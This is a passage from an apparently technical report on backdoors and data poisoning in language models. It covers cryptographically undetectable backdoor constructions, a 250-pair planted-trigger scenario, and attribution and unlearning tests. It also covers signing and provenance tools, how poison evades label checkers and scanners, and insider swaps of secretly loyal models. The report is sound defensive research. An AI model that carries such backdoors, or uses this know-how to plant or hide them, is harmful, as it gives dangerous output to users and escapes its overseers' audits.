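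Detecting a trigger inside a model doesn't necessarily show how to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models of 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German when a prompt contains a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not control the switch. Removing certain other features suppressed the switch.

### Backdoors planted by whoever trains the model

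Some backdoors are provably undetectable by any practical audit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays a provider to train a model for approving loans. The model does well on the bank's test applications, but the provider can make it approve any application by slightly changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount, and can sell this service to applicants.

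A provider can build such a backdoor with digital signatures. The provider adds a component that treats part of each input as a message and part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the component overrides the model's answer. Finding an input that triggers the backdoor would require forging a signature, so no amount of querying will reveal it. Someone who inspects the parameters might still notice the extra component.

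Another construction withstands even that inspection, though the proof covers only simple networks with one hidden layer. One such network classifies an input $x$ by computing

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sign}\left(\sum_i w_i \cos\left(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\right)\right)$$

An honest trainer picks the $g_i$ and $b_i$ at random and learns only the $w_i$. A malicious trainer picks the $g_i$ so that adding a secret key to $x$ shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses the sign of every term and therefore the answer. Without the key, telling these $g_i$ from random ones is as hard as the lattice problems behind much of post-quantum cryptography.

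The trainer can plant this backdoor using exactly the data the customer supplied, so a complete and accurate lineage record would not reveal it. A verifier would also have to check where the random numbers came from. The scheme by Choi and colleagues derives the starting parameters from a hash of the data, which should block this backdoor.

Neither proof applies directly to someone who controls only data. The supplier's saboteur can't add a component to the network or choose its random numbers. The model has to learn the backdoor from the 250 pairs during the company's own training, which can leave traces such as unusual representations or memorised text. Goldwasser and colleagues write that data-poisoning strategies "likely fail to be undetectable", citing the spectral signatures of Tran and colleagues. They did not prove this, and spectral signatures have since missed a lot of poisoned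 data. The proofs are a more direct warning about the company's base model, whose maker controlled the data, the code and the random numbers, although nobody has extended the stronger construction to a full-size language model.

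## Can bad behaviour be traced to its data and undone?

Suppose a customer reports that the company's assistant gave dangerous instructions in reply to a question containing an odd phrase. The engineers repeat the question with and without the phrase, and the assistant complies only when the phrase is there. They now want to know where the behaviour came from.

Tracing bad behaviour to its data could mean finding which data the model saw (lineage), which training text resembles the question or the answer (text search), or which examples caused the answer (attribution). Hohensinner and colleagues point out that a model's parameters contain no links back to the training data, so lineage needs a separate record of what was used. Text search needs a stored copy of the data, and attribution usually needs both the data and the model.

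### Text that matches the answer

The best-known search tool is OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025 for its OLMo models, whose training data is public. Its index sorts every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows, so the software can look up a phrase the way a person looks up a word in a dictionary. OLMoTrace finds stretches of a model's answer that appear word for word in the training data, keeps the longest and most unusual ones, and shows documents that contain them. This takes seconds, even with trillions of tokens.

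A match between a model's answer and its training data shows that the text was in the data, but the model may have learned the same thing from a paraphrase or from many other pages. The text that caused the answer may also share no words with it. In Phantom Transfer, training on short answers about subjects like software made models favour Ronald Reagan, so a search for text praising him would find only innocent documents.

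Searching for the assistant's dangerous answer might similarly lead the engineers to a chemistry textbook. The odd phrase in the question is a better clue. A plain search of the stored fine-tuning files for it would find all 250 planted pairs in minutes. The engineers need attribution when they have a bad answer but don't know what triggered it, or when the trigger has no fixed wording.

### The influence function

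An influence function estimates how a model would have behaved without a particular training example. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give it as

$$I(z, z') = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, z')^\top \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta L(\theta, z)$$

Here $z$ is a training example, such as one of the supplier's pairs, and $z'$ is the behaviour to explain, such as the customer's question with the dangerous answer. $L$ is the loss and $\theta$ is the trained model's parameters. Each gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ lists how fast the loss on that text changes with each parameter. $H$, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions in which the rest of the data tightly constrains the parameters. A high positive score means that removing $z$ should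 make the behaviour less likely. With $n$ training examples, the predicted rise in the loss on $z'$ from removing $z$ is $I/n$.

In a simple example, a model has one parameter, $\theta$, and always outputs it. The loss on an example $z$ is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$, so the gradient is $\theta - z$ and the Hessian is 1. Nine clean examples have the value 0 and a planted one has the value 10, so training sets $\theta$ to their average, 1. To find which examples pull the model towards 10, we set $z' = 10$, where the gradient is $-9$. The planted example scores $(-9)(-9) = 81$ and each clean one scores $(-9)(1) = -9$. The formula predicts that removing the planted example would raise the loss on 10 by $81/10 = 8.1$. Retraining on the nine zeros actually raises it by 9.5, from 40.5 to 50, so the estimate is slightly low, but the scores correctly rank the planted example above the clean ones.

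Nobody can do this calculation exactly for a large language model. With 7 billion parameters, the Hessian would have 49 billion billion entries, and the gradients for the supplier's 50,000 pairs would take up about 700 terabytes at two bytes per number. Practical methods therefore compress each gradient, usually by multiplying it by a random matrix that roughly preserves how similar any two gradients are. They also simplify the Hessian or leave it out. K-FAC splits it into small blocks for each layer, TrackStar estimates it from the compressed gradients, and GradSim only compares gradients.

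Even an exact calculation might not answer the engineers' question. The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, but developers normally stop earlier. It also measures the effect of each example separately. A backdoor taught by 250 pairs would probably survive the removal of any one of them, so each pair could have almost no measured effect even though together they caused the behaviour.

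### How well attribution works

The surest way to test a tracing method is to retrain the model without some of the data and see whether its behaviour changes as the method predicted. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on 400 retrained copies of GPT-2. MAGIC, which works backwards through every step of training, produced predictions that had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the real results. The correlation was 0.39 for SOURCE, which divides training into a few segments, and 0.26 and 0.18 for two influence-function methods that use only the finished model. MAGIC is therefore the obvious choice for a fine-tuning run that the company can repeat, but it can't be used on a downloaded base model if only the final parameters are available.

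Sindlinger and colleagues checked what text the scores pick out. They trained pairs of small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, one with and one without the sentences containing a certain grammatical pattern or fact. For questions that only the first model got right, they counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences came from the removed set. The share reached 86% for one grammatical pattern but no more than 30% for words such as "himself", where a keyword search scored 100%. For facts it was at most 35%. When the question was about Paris and France, the highest-ranked sentences often mentioned only one of the two.

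The largest models on which tracing has been tested so far have about 70 billion parameters. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compressed the gradients of 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for a model of this size into an index of about 1.4 terabytes. Scoring 1,000 answers against the whole index took 14 minutes. A judge model rated the relevance of the top-ranked example for each answer at 2.9 out of 5 on average, so the results are useful leads but weak evidence of cause. Nobody has shown that this works on a full pre-training dataset.

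Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, simplified LoRIF further and processed 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight H100 chips. They tested the simplified method on models that began giving harmful advice on unrelated subjects after training on insecure code. They compared the gradients of the harmful answers with those of insecure and secure code. A random piece of insecure code scored higher than a random piece of secure code 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model but only 60.4% in a Qwen model, where chance in both cases would be 50%. The link is real, since the code and the advice share almost no words, but in the Qwen model it is too weak to identify individual examples.

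### Tests on planted poison

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments close to the supplier's case in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*. In one, they mixed 250 harmful question-and-answer pairs with 4,750 clean ones. In the other, they planted a backdoor in 5% of 5,000 examples by adding the trigger "TY" to the start of the request and changing the sentiment of the reply. They fine-tuned three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on each dataset and tested seven methods for finding the examples behind the bad answers.

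On the backdoor in Llama-2-7B, 5.3% of the standard influence function's top ten examples were poisoned, about the same as the 5% expected by chance. On the harmful pairs, LESS, which compares gradients after adjusting for their size, got 90% of its top ten right but only 24% of its top 250. The study's own method, RepT, got more than 96% of its top 250 right in every test. It compares examples by the model's internal representation at the end of the request and by the change to that representation that would produce the first token of the reply.

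RepT's results are excellent, but they may have a simple explanation. The traced requests contained "TY", so any method that detects shared triggers would find the poisoned examples, as would a text search. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) uses a harder test, with 500 poisoned examples and another 500 in which the trigger is present but harmless. A method that detects only the trigger could not tell the two groups apart. The poison in the RepT tests was also ten times as concentrated as in the supplier's file.

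Attribution scores could become evidence in a dispute between the company and the supplier, but different methods can give different answers. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. Retraining would settle the dispute, but it takes a lot of compute. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of grammar, checking the attributions this way took about 5,700 GPU-hours.

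### A model that names its datasets

Another approach is to train the model to label its answers by source dataset. In *DEBUGLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave each of five training datasets a label and trained a model on two versions of every example. One was the ordinary request and reply. The other added a debug marker before the request and the dataset's label after the reply. When a developer later puts the marker before a question, the model outputs an answer followed by a dataset label.

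On new questions, DebugLM models based on Llama-3-8B and Qwen-3-8B identified the right dataset about 96% of the time. A separate 1-billion-parameter classifier that used only the finished answers did slightly better, at 98% to 99%. The five datasets covered distinct material, including invented authors, medical advice and hazardous science, so the subject of an answer often reveals its source. DebugLM did better when the answer was a single letter, which gives a text-matching method almost no text to use.

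Answers took about 50% longer in debug mode. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the Llama model's score fell from 58.6% to 52.1% and the Qwen model's from 70.1% to 68.7%. These drops are measured against the original models, so ordinary fine-tuning may explain part of the loss. A company also can't add the labels to a model it has already trained.

Mo and colleagues did not test DebugLM on poisoned data. The supplier's planted pairs would carry the supplier's label, which could help trace them. But if another dataset also contained dangerous requests, the model might output that dataset's label instead, because it learns which dataset an answer resembles. A saboteur could make this error more likely by writing the planted pairs in another supplier's style. The debug marker also works like a backdoor trigger, so an attacker who knew it could plant examples that pair it with false labels. Mo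 and colleagues acknowledge that someone could deliberately fine-tune a model to give false labels.

### Reading what a dataset teaches

The engineers can also predict what a dataset will teach before they train on it. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues did this for Dolci, a public preference dataset, in *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026). They used a sparse autoencoder to list the features of each preferred and rejected reply, grouped related features, and looked for groups that were more common in one kind of reply than the other. They compared each part of the dataset with the rest, so that a difference found throughout the dataset, such as preferred replies being longer, would not count.

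They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the data. Their predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much each group of features changed overall, and 58% of the variation in changes for particular kinds of request. They also found with this method that parts of Dolci favoured complying with unsafe requests, and the trained model did become easier to misuse.

This method could expose a supplier who slants thousands of preference labels. It would be less reliable for 250 planted pairs in 50,000, which are 0.5% of one delivery and less of the final mixture. This is because the specific kinds of request that were harder to predict were also a small share of the data, often about 0.1%. The supplier's file also has no rejected replies to compare against, though Bhalla and colleagues built a version of the method for such data.

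### Following the supplier's file

Suppose the engineers don't recognise the odd phrase as the trigger, and have only a few dangerous answers the assistant should have refused to give. The fine-tuning mixture has 150,000 examples, 48,000 of them from the supplier. At the speed Reddy and colleagues report, computing the gradients would take about ten minutes. The engineers should score each example on both the dangerous answer and a refusal, then rank by the difference. Otherwise, harmless examples on the same subject could fill the top of the list. Sindlinger and colleagues found that this kind of contrast was essential for two of their four grammatical patterns.

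The ranking will be noisy, but lineage can make it more useful. The supplier provided 32% of the mixture, so if 70 of the top 100 examples came from the supplier, its file deserves a closer look. If most of those 70 came from contractor team B, the engineers can read those first and look for a shared phrase.

The lineage record then links the file to the assistant, the legal version and the small model. Attribution could not have linked the file to the small model, because it could have traced that model's behaviour only to the synthetic examples the assistant wrote for it. The engineers should try the phrase on all three models, since the small one may not have picked up the backdoor.

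### Four ways to repair the models

The company can go back to an earlier checkpoint, retrain without the file, fine-tune the behaviour away, or try to make the model unlearn the planted pairs.

| Repair | What the company needs to know | Evidence that it removes a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | When the file, or anything derived from it, first entered training | Certain for poison from that file, if the record is right |
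| Retraining without the file | Every copy of the file and everything derived from it | Good |
| Further fine-tuning | The behaviour, and preferably the trigger | Mixed |
| Unlearning | Which examples to forget | Poor |

A checkpoint saved before the file entered training can't contain anything learned from it. But developers shuffle their data. If the 250 planted pairs are spread evenly over 1,000 training steps, the first will probably appear within the first ten, so the only useful checkpoint is the base model, and the company must repeat the fine-tuning from there without the file. If a file entered late in pre-training, an earlier checkpoint could save most of the cost of a new run.

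Retraining has the best experimental support. It nearly eliminated the backdoors in Tran and colleagues' image classifiers. For language models, the evidence mostly concerns unwanted behaviour other than backdoors. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) found that leaving out one dataset made a model less likely to reject true statements. Quirke and colleagues describe an experiment in which removing the examples that attribution identified as responsible reduced harmful behaviour about as much as using a leading harmful-content classifier did.

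The removal has to be thorough. Bhalla and colleagues filtered questionable fan fiction out of the preference data, but the model still became more inclined to write it. They found a larger set of similar examples in the data for the earlier fine-tuning stage. Similarly, when Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that most directly supported certain facts from a model's Wikipedia training data, its accuracy fell only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5%, perhaps because it could guess the facts from related text.

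A backdoor with a nonsense phrase should be easier to remove, because the model can't learn it from any other text. But the company would be wise to drop all of team B's pairs, or the whole delivery, not just the examples attribution ranks highest. If attribution found 150 of the 250, the remaining 100 could still plant the backdoor, since 90 poisoned examples were enough in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*.

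Fine-tuning the behaviour away is cheaper and requires no lineage record, but it is unreliable: clean preference training has disabled one backdoor and left another almost intact. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) found that backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training against prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. Training against those prompts could even teach the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) measured the statistical traces that individual documents leave in OLMo 2 and found that about nine-tenths of the average effect survived the full post-training sequence. It did not test backdoors, but its result is another reason to doubt that later training simply overwrites what a model learned earlier.

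The company knows the phrase, so it can train the assistant to refuse dangerous requests that contain it. This would probably work for that exact phrase, though a shortened or misspelled version might still set off the backdoor.

Unlearning means changing a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain examples. It depends on lineage or attribution to identify those examples. A common method adjusts the parameters to make the examples less likely, while training on other data to preserve the model's general ability. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Pawelczyk and colleagues tested several unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models and found that the effects of the poison remained, even with a fairly large amount of computation.

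As a stopgap, DebugLM lets the developer put a dataset's label before a request, which makes the model refuse if the request resembles that dataset. In tests, the model refused such requests almost every time. The label hides the behaviour without removing it, and would also make the assistant refuse many ordinary questions like those in the supplier's 49,750 honest pairs.

Retraining is the best choice for the supplier's file. Fine-tuning takes fairly little compute to repeat, and leaving out the whole delivery also removes any second, undiscovered trigger. The company then has to rebuild the legal version from the repaired assistant. If the small model also responds to the phrase, the company should have the repaired assistant write 200,000 new examples and retrain the small model on them.

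## Which tools do which job?

To repair its models, the company needs an unchanged copy of the supplier's file, a record of where the file went, and a way to search it. No single product provides all three. A typical company would combine cloud storage, a version-control tool, a log of training runs and perhaps a standard description of each dataset. None of these detects poisoned data, so the company has to add detection separately.

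lakeFS (2025), which makes software for versioning very large data stores, took over DVC, an open-source tool that does the same for smaller datasets. DVC continues as a separate project, and its 2026 releases include Iterative's *dvc 3.67.1*. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a tool for signing models. Its latest release, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), is still labelled alpha, although the tool's makers called version 1.0 stable.

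The formats for describing datasets are changing too. *Croissant Format Specification* (2026), from the industry consortium MLCommons, defines version 1.1 of its format. SPDX and CycloneDX began as formats for a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components, and now also cover models and datasets. SPDX's *News & Announcements* lists a release candidate for version 3.1 in January 2026 but no final release by September. ISO, the international standards body, is still consulting its members on version 3.0. CycloneDX 1.7 became a formal standard with Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025). CycloneDX announced version 2.0 for autumn 2026 and expected Ecma's approval in December.

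| Job | Tool or format | What it records or tests | What it can prove | What it misses | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing | OpenSSF Model Signing | The hash of every file in a folder | The files have not changed since a named party signed them | Poison already in the files | Version 1.1.1, labelled alpha |
| Signing | Sigstore | Who signed what, in a public log | A certain identity made the signature | Whether the signer was honest | In use at several large software registries |
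| Storage | Object locks | A ban on overwriting or deleting one version of a file | That version is the one first stored | New versions under the same name | Standard in large cloud services |
| Registry checks | Hugging Face's scanners | Malware and risky code in uploaded files | Little; a pass means the scanners found no known threat | Learned backdoors and poisoned text | Run at every upload |
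| Versions | DVC | Hashes of data files and the commands that made them | Which version a recorded step used | Who wrote each row | Version 3.67.1; lakeFS maintains it |
| Versions | lakeFS | Snapshots of a whole data store | What the store held at each snapshot | Who wrote each row | Open source, with a paid version |
| Run log | MLflow | Settings, results and datasets of training runs | What the training code logged | Data the code did not log | Open source |
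| Lineage | OpenLineage | Inputs and outputs of data-processing jobs | What the connected jobs reported | Jobs that send no reports | Open standard |
| Catalogue | JFrog AI Catalog | A model's origin, licence and training context | What its sources and editors entered | Anything they left out | Commercial |
| Description | SPDX dataset profile | How people collected and processed a dataset | With a signature, who made the claims | False or missing claims | 3.0 in use, 3.1 in testing |
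| Description | CycloneDX | A model's components, including datasets | With a signature, who made the claims | Undeclared datasets | 1.7 is the standard, 2.0 due |
| Description | Croissant | A dataset's files, structure and history | With hashes, that a download matches | History nobody entered | Version 1.1 |
| Description | Data and Trust Alliance standards | A dataset's source, history and permitted use | With a signature, who made the claims | False or missing claims | Version 1 published |
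| Description | Content Credentials | How someone made and edited one media file | Which device or program signed the record | Files without a record | Open standard |
| Detection | Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | Odd groups among a classifier's examples | Nothing; it lists suspects | Rare or subtle poison | Open source |
| Detection | Cleanlab | Labels that disagree with a model's predictions | Nothing; it lists suspects | Triggers the model has learned | Open-source library and paid products |
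| Attribution | Bergson and similar libraries | Which examples influenced an answer | Nothing without retraining | Behaviour nobody has noticed | Open source |

### Signing tools and locks

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* that OpenSSF's tool can sign datasets and model files together with one signature, so the company could use it on the supplier's delivery. The tool currently signs little more than file names and hashes, but its makers plan to add details such as the sources of training data.

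That puts it at the first of CoSAI's three maturity levels. At the second level, signatures link a model to the datasets and earlier models it came from. At the third, software can check signed statements about a model's history against the company's rules and, for instance, reject any model trained on untrusted data.

The tool's settings and bugs can also undermine the check. Sigstore's *Releases* describes an option, added in version 1.1.0, to ignore files that are in the folder but not on the signed list. If the company uses this option and its training job reads every file in the folder, an insider can add a file of 250 planted pairs and the check will still pass. The release notes also describe a bug in version 1.0 that could make the command-line program report success after a signature check had failed. Version 1.0.1 fixed the bug, but a company that automated its checks with version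 1.0 should run them again.

Sigstore, the signing service that the tool uses by default, records each signature in a public log that accepts new entries but no edits. The software registries PyPI and Maven Central also use Sigstore. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* says the log helps expose a rogue insider who signs a model in the company's name, provided someone monitors it. An honest entry for the supplier's delivery would look normal.

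OpenSSF describes a prototype that automatically signs models as people upload them to Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets. This is convenient, but CoSAI advises signing earlier, as soon as the model exists.

Large cloud services offer write-once storage through object locks, which last for a set period. Amazon's service has a strict mode that binds even the account's owner and a looser one that certain administrators can override. The lock protects only one version of a file, so someone can still upload a newer version under the same name, and a training job that loads the file only by name will get the newer one. The job should load the exact version and check its hash.

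### Version control and run logs

DVC saves a small text file with each dataset's hash alongside the company's code. It can also record each file's lineage, meaning the command and inputs that produced it. By default, DVC uses MD5, which researchers broke in 2004, so an attacker can prepare a harmless file and a poisoned one with the same hash. DVC is good at catching accidental changes, but the company should also keep a SHA-256 hash of each dataset.

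lakeFS gives ordinary cloud storage the features of a code repository. Engineers can put new data on a separate branch and merge it into the main store later. The company could receive every delivery this way and have lakeFS run a check before each merge. That would be a convenient place for a poison detector, but the company has to supply the detector.

MLflow and OpenLineage record only what is reported to them. If an engineer loads extra data into a training run with code that never calls MLflow, the log will have no entry for that data. OpenLineage will likewise have no record of a processing job that sends it no reports.

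Commercial catalogues collect such records in one place. JFrog's *Understanding ML-BOM in AI Catalog* describes software that gathers a model's details from wherever the model is stored and lets authorised users edit some of them. This saves typing, but the catalogue can't collect details that nobody published, and few model listings name a training dataset.

### Descriptions that travel with a dataset

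MLCommons (2026) reports that 700,000 datasets carry Croissant descriptions. Version 1.1 of Croissant can record the sources, processing steps and people behind a dataset, a file or a single row, using the W3C vocabulary of entities, activities and agents. But this history is optional, while the required fields cover details such as the name, licence, creator and files. Sites that host datasets can also generate a description from whatever documentation exists, so the 700,000 figure doesn't measure how many datasets have a usable lineage record.

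File hashes are optional in Croissant, though the specification strongly recommends them for datasets with version numbers. The SHA-256 hashes in its opening example are wrong, with 32 hexadecimal characters instead of 64. For datasets that update continuously, the specification advises leaving out the hashes of files that are still changing, so a hash check can't detect tampering with those files.

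SPDX has fields for how people collected and processed the data, but the two conformance rules in its *Dataset* both concern licences. A supplier could follow both rules and still say almost nothing useful about who wrote the examples. The Data and Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, has a similar set of fields for businesses that buy and sell data.

Content Credentials are signed records that a camera or editing program attaches to an individual media file, such as a picture, to show how someone made or changed it. They could help a company that trains on photographs, provided that websites have not stripped them out. They would be of little use for 50,000 short rows of text.

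### A sample record for the supplier's file

This shortened SPDX record describes the supplier's delivery. It follows the layout of *Dataset example 2*, a draft sample for a collection of face photographs, but leaves out the licence entries and some other required details.

```json
[
  {
    "type": "CreationInfo",
    "@id": "_:info",
    "specVersion": "3.0.1",
    "createdBy": ["urn:example:supplier"],
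    "created": "2026-03-02T00:00:00Z"
  },
  {
    "type": "dataset_DatasetPackage",
    "spdxId": "urn:example:qa-delivery",
    "creationInfo": "_:info",
    "name": "assistant-qa-50k",
    "software_packageVersion": "1.0.0",
    "dataset_datasetType": ["text"],
    "dataset_dataCollectionProcess": "Ten contractor teams, A to J, wrote 5,000 pairs each. Each pair's ID begins with the team's letter.",
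    "dataset_dataPreprocessing": [
      "Script dedupe 2.3 removed duplicates",
      "Safety filter 4.1 flagged no answers"
    ],
    "verifiedUsing": [
      {
        "type": "Hash",
        "algorithm": "sha256",
        "hashValue": "(64 characters)"
      }
    ]
  },
  {
    "type": "Relationship",
    "relationshipType": "trainedOn",
    "from": "urn:example:assistant-v1",
    "to": ["urn:example:qa-delivery"]
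  }
]
```

An investigator should look first at `createdBy`, which shows that the supplier wrote this description of its own data. Everything in the description is therefore the supplier's claim. The hash under `verifiedUsing` confirms that the file in storage is the one the supplier described.

The collection field would let the investigator pull out team B's 5,000 pairs, but only because the supplier explained the IDs. The field accepts any text, and in the face-photograph sample it lists laboratory sessions, stock agencies and the photo-sharing site Flickr as sources but doesn't show which pictures came from which. The preprocessing field records the filter's version, so if that version is faulty, the company can look for other deliveries that passed through it.

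After training, the company adds the `trainedOn` entry, which lets it trace the file to the assistant. To also find the legal version and the small model, it needs similar entries for those models and for the synthetic examples. It also needs entries for the filtered and mixed files to show which pairs the filter kept.

### A bill of materials lists what its author declares

A bill of materials is like the ingredients list on a packet of food, which the manufacturer writes, though people sometimes treat it as the result of an inspection. If an insider slips an undeclared file into a training run, the bill of materials can be valid and still not mention it. *Software Transparency Is Changing* (Schleifer, 2026) summarises a podcast in which Allan Friedman, a pioneer of software bills of materials, discusses their limits. One of his themes is that an inventory of components is only a start.

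Even a declared dataset can be hard to identify. In a sample from CycloneDX, the entry for a speech model points to a separate entry for its training data. That entry gives a download address and the version "SNAPSHOT", but no hash. If the data at that address later changed, nobody could tell from the entry which version the model had trained on.

In *From Model to Trust*, Maruseac (2025) hopes to combine signatures, model descriptions and bills of materials so that a company can look up which of its models were trained on a poisoned dataset. This would automate the search the company did by hand after discovering the trigger. It would work only if someone had already identified the poisoned dataset and every record identified that dataset in the same way, preferably by its hash.

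Better tools can catch some false claims. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) describes software that builds a bill of materials from a project's code, guides and web pages and flags contradictions between these sources, such as two different licences. CycloneDX 2.0 will attach an author, a method and supporting evidence to each claim, and will let a supplier and an auditor state opposite conclusions in one document. Neither would reveal a dataset that no source mentions.

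### Model-file scanners look for code

A scanner that marks a model as safe has usually checked the file, not the model's behaviour. Many models come in a Python format called pickle, which stores instructions for rebuilding an object. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that these instructions can run any code on the computer that loads the file. Hugging Face therefore lists the outside code that each pickle file calls and highlights anything suspicious. According to its *Malware Scanning* page, it also checks every file for malware each time someone uploads a change.

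A learned backdoor consists of ordinary parameters, not code, so a scanner that looks for dangerous instructions will not detect it. Safetensors, a newer format that stores only the numbers and some basic labels, prevents the code attack altogether, but it does not remove a learned backdoor. The supplier's text file would also pass the scan, because it contains only questions and answers.

Descriptions of these services can mislead. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page for JFrog promises to detect "malicious behavior in machine learning models", but this refers to the behaviour of code inside the file. The scanners can also miss the malicious code they are meant to find. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) reports that the security firm uploaded a malicious pickle file to a test page on Hugging Face and it was not detected. Microsoft's trigger scanner, by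 contrast, runs the model and looks for backdoors.

### Poison detectors and label checkers

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library that IBM started, includes activation clustering and spectral signatures. Their inventors tested both methods on deliberate poison, but neither suits the supplier's file, where the pairs have no labels and the poison is rare. The library also includes code for poisoning attacks, so a company can plant test poison in a copy of its own data and measure how much a detector catches.

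Cleanlab's open-source library looks for label errors, and the tests of its main method used ordinary and artificial errors rather than triggers. It splits the data into, say, five parts, trains a classifier on four of them and has it predict the labels in the fifth. It repeats this until every example has a prediction from a classifier that did not train on it. For each label $j$, it then computes a threshold:

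$$t_j = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{x \text{ labelled } j} \hat{p}(j \mid x)$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of examples labelled $j$, and $\hat{p}(j \mid x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to label $j$ for example $x$. The library flags an example if the classifier gives some other label a probability that reaches that label's threshold. Suppose the company checks the training data for its safety filter, and the threshold for "harmful" is 0.8. If someone has accidentally labelled a bomb-making request "harmless" and the classifier gives "harmful" a probability of 0.9, the library flags the request.

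A backdoor can get past this check because the classifier learns it too. Suppose an attacker adds a trigger phrase to 250 harmful requests and labels them all "harmless". Each classifier trains on about 200 of them and predicts labels for the other 50. The more reliably it learns that the phrase means "harmless", the more often its predictions will match the attacker's labels, and the fewer poisoned examples the library will flag.

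*Data Provenance*, a guide from the research organisation RAND, connects its advice to training-data poisoning. The products it suggests include CycloneDX and Cleanlab's Trustworthy Language Model, which scores how reliable a model's answers are. Both can be useful, but neither is designed to find planted triggers.

Open attribution libraries such as Bergson, TRAK and Kronfluence need a bad answer to start from, so they cannot be the first to detect poisoning. OLMoTrace and DebugLM also start from an answer that someone wants to trace. Tests of RepT measured how many planted pairs it finds, but the retraining tests of Bergson's methods did not measure this.

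### When would an alarm sound?

Suppose the company uses signed files, an object lock, lakeFS, MLflow, an SPDX record, a malware scanner and standard benchmarks. None of them flags a problem. The supplier's file arrives with a valid signature, and the scanner finds no malware in it. The hashes match before training, MLflow logs the right dataset, and the finished assistant gets normal benchmark scores.

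The first warning comes when a customer types the phrase and reports the answer, or when a monitor flags dangerous instructions from the assistant. The records then become useful, because the engineers can search the locked copy for the phrase, use the IDs to trace the planted pairs to team B, and find the models that trained on the file.

If the company had a language model read each pair before lakeFS merged the delivery, the first warning could come on the day the file arrived. Lamerton and Roger's small test suggests that the model would flag enough of the planted pairs for a human reviewer to notice the shared phrase. Running Microsoft's scanner on the finished assistant would probably not help.

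If an intruder instead added the same 250 pairs to the file after the company had signed it, the hash check before training would fail, and the lakeFS history could show which account made the change. Neither would reveal pairs that an altered training program added after loading the file.

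## Which defence should come first?

Few companies have the resources for secure infrastructure, complete training records and thorough poison detection all at once. Banerjee and Aarne want investment in all three, along with monitoring of models in use, because no single method gives complete protection. That is good advice for a government planning a research programme, but a company has to choose what its engineers should do next, and that choice depends largely on which attacker it fears.

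### Locking down the models

An insider who can write to a company's servers could fine-tune a copy of the assistant to be secretly loyal and swap it for the real one, without poisoning any training data. Forethought, a research organisation, thinks this is probably the easiest way to get a secretly loyal model into use at a company that doesn't reliably prevent such swaps. The attacker doesn't have to get poisoned examples past a filter or hope that the behaviour survives post-training. Earlier audits offer no protection, because the auditors examined the model that the insider replaced.

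Changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, could also be enough. Banerjee and Aarne point out that a malicious prompt could contain the trigger for a backdoor already in the model.

The best argument for starting with infrastructure is that attackers can choose how to attack. Suppose swapping the model would succeed half the time, while poisoning the data would succeed 10% of the time (a 20% chance of passing the filter, then a 50% chance of passing the audit). A better filter might halve that 10%, but an attacker who could do either would still swap the model and succeed half the time. Preventing swaps would cut this attacker's chances from 50% to 10%.

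It would do nothing to stop attackers who can't reach the servers, such as the saboteur at the supplier or someone who plants text in web comments. Banerjee and Aarne consider both these attackers and insiders, and they rank data poisoning above other routes. Much of their apparent disagreement with Forethought disappears once the attacker's access is specified.

Neither side has measured how much easier a swap would be. Banerjee and Aarne propose government exercises that could help. Teams from intelligence agencies would try to break into AI companies' systems, while private security firms would try to poison models on separate test equipment. The poisoning teams would start with full access and knowledge of the defences, and get less help in each later round. The round in which they began to fail would show roughly how much protection a company needs.

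### Recording the data or searching it

The main argument for putting records before detection is that a company can run next year's detector on data it kept this year, but it can't reliably reconstruct what it failed to record. Stored data also helps auditors of the finished model. In Lamerton and Roger's tests, reading the data worked better than questioning the model.

The case for putting detection first is that lineage records would not have shown that the supplier's file was poisoned. A company could spend years recording exactly where its data came from without discovering that any of it was poisoned. And when it downloads a model whose maker discloses nothing, an audit is the only check it can make.

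But passing a check is only weak evidence that data is clean. Banerjee and Aarne say they know of no technique that detects Phantom Transfer, the attack that hides a preference in ordinary-looking answers. That now looks slightly too pessimistic, because a different judge model later detected some of the poison, but nobody has shown a filter that reliably stops the attack.

The size of the dataset should determine which defence comes first. If a company can check all its data properly, it should do so before training. If the data is too large for that, a good record of where it came from at least lets the company check it later.

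### Forethought's three plans

In January 2026 Forethought described three levels of protection that AI companies might reach, and asked what research would be useful at each. All three levels include audits of the trained model's answers and internals.

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
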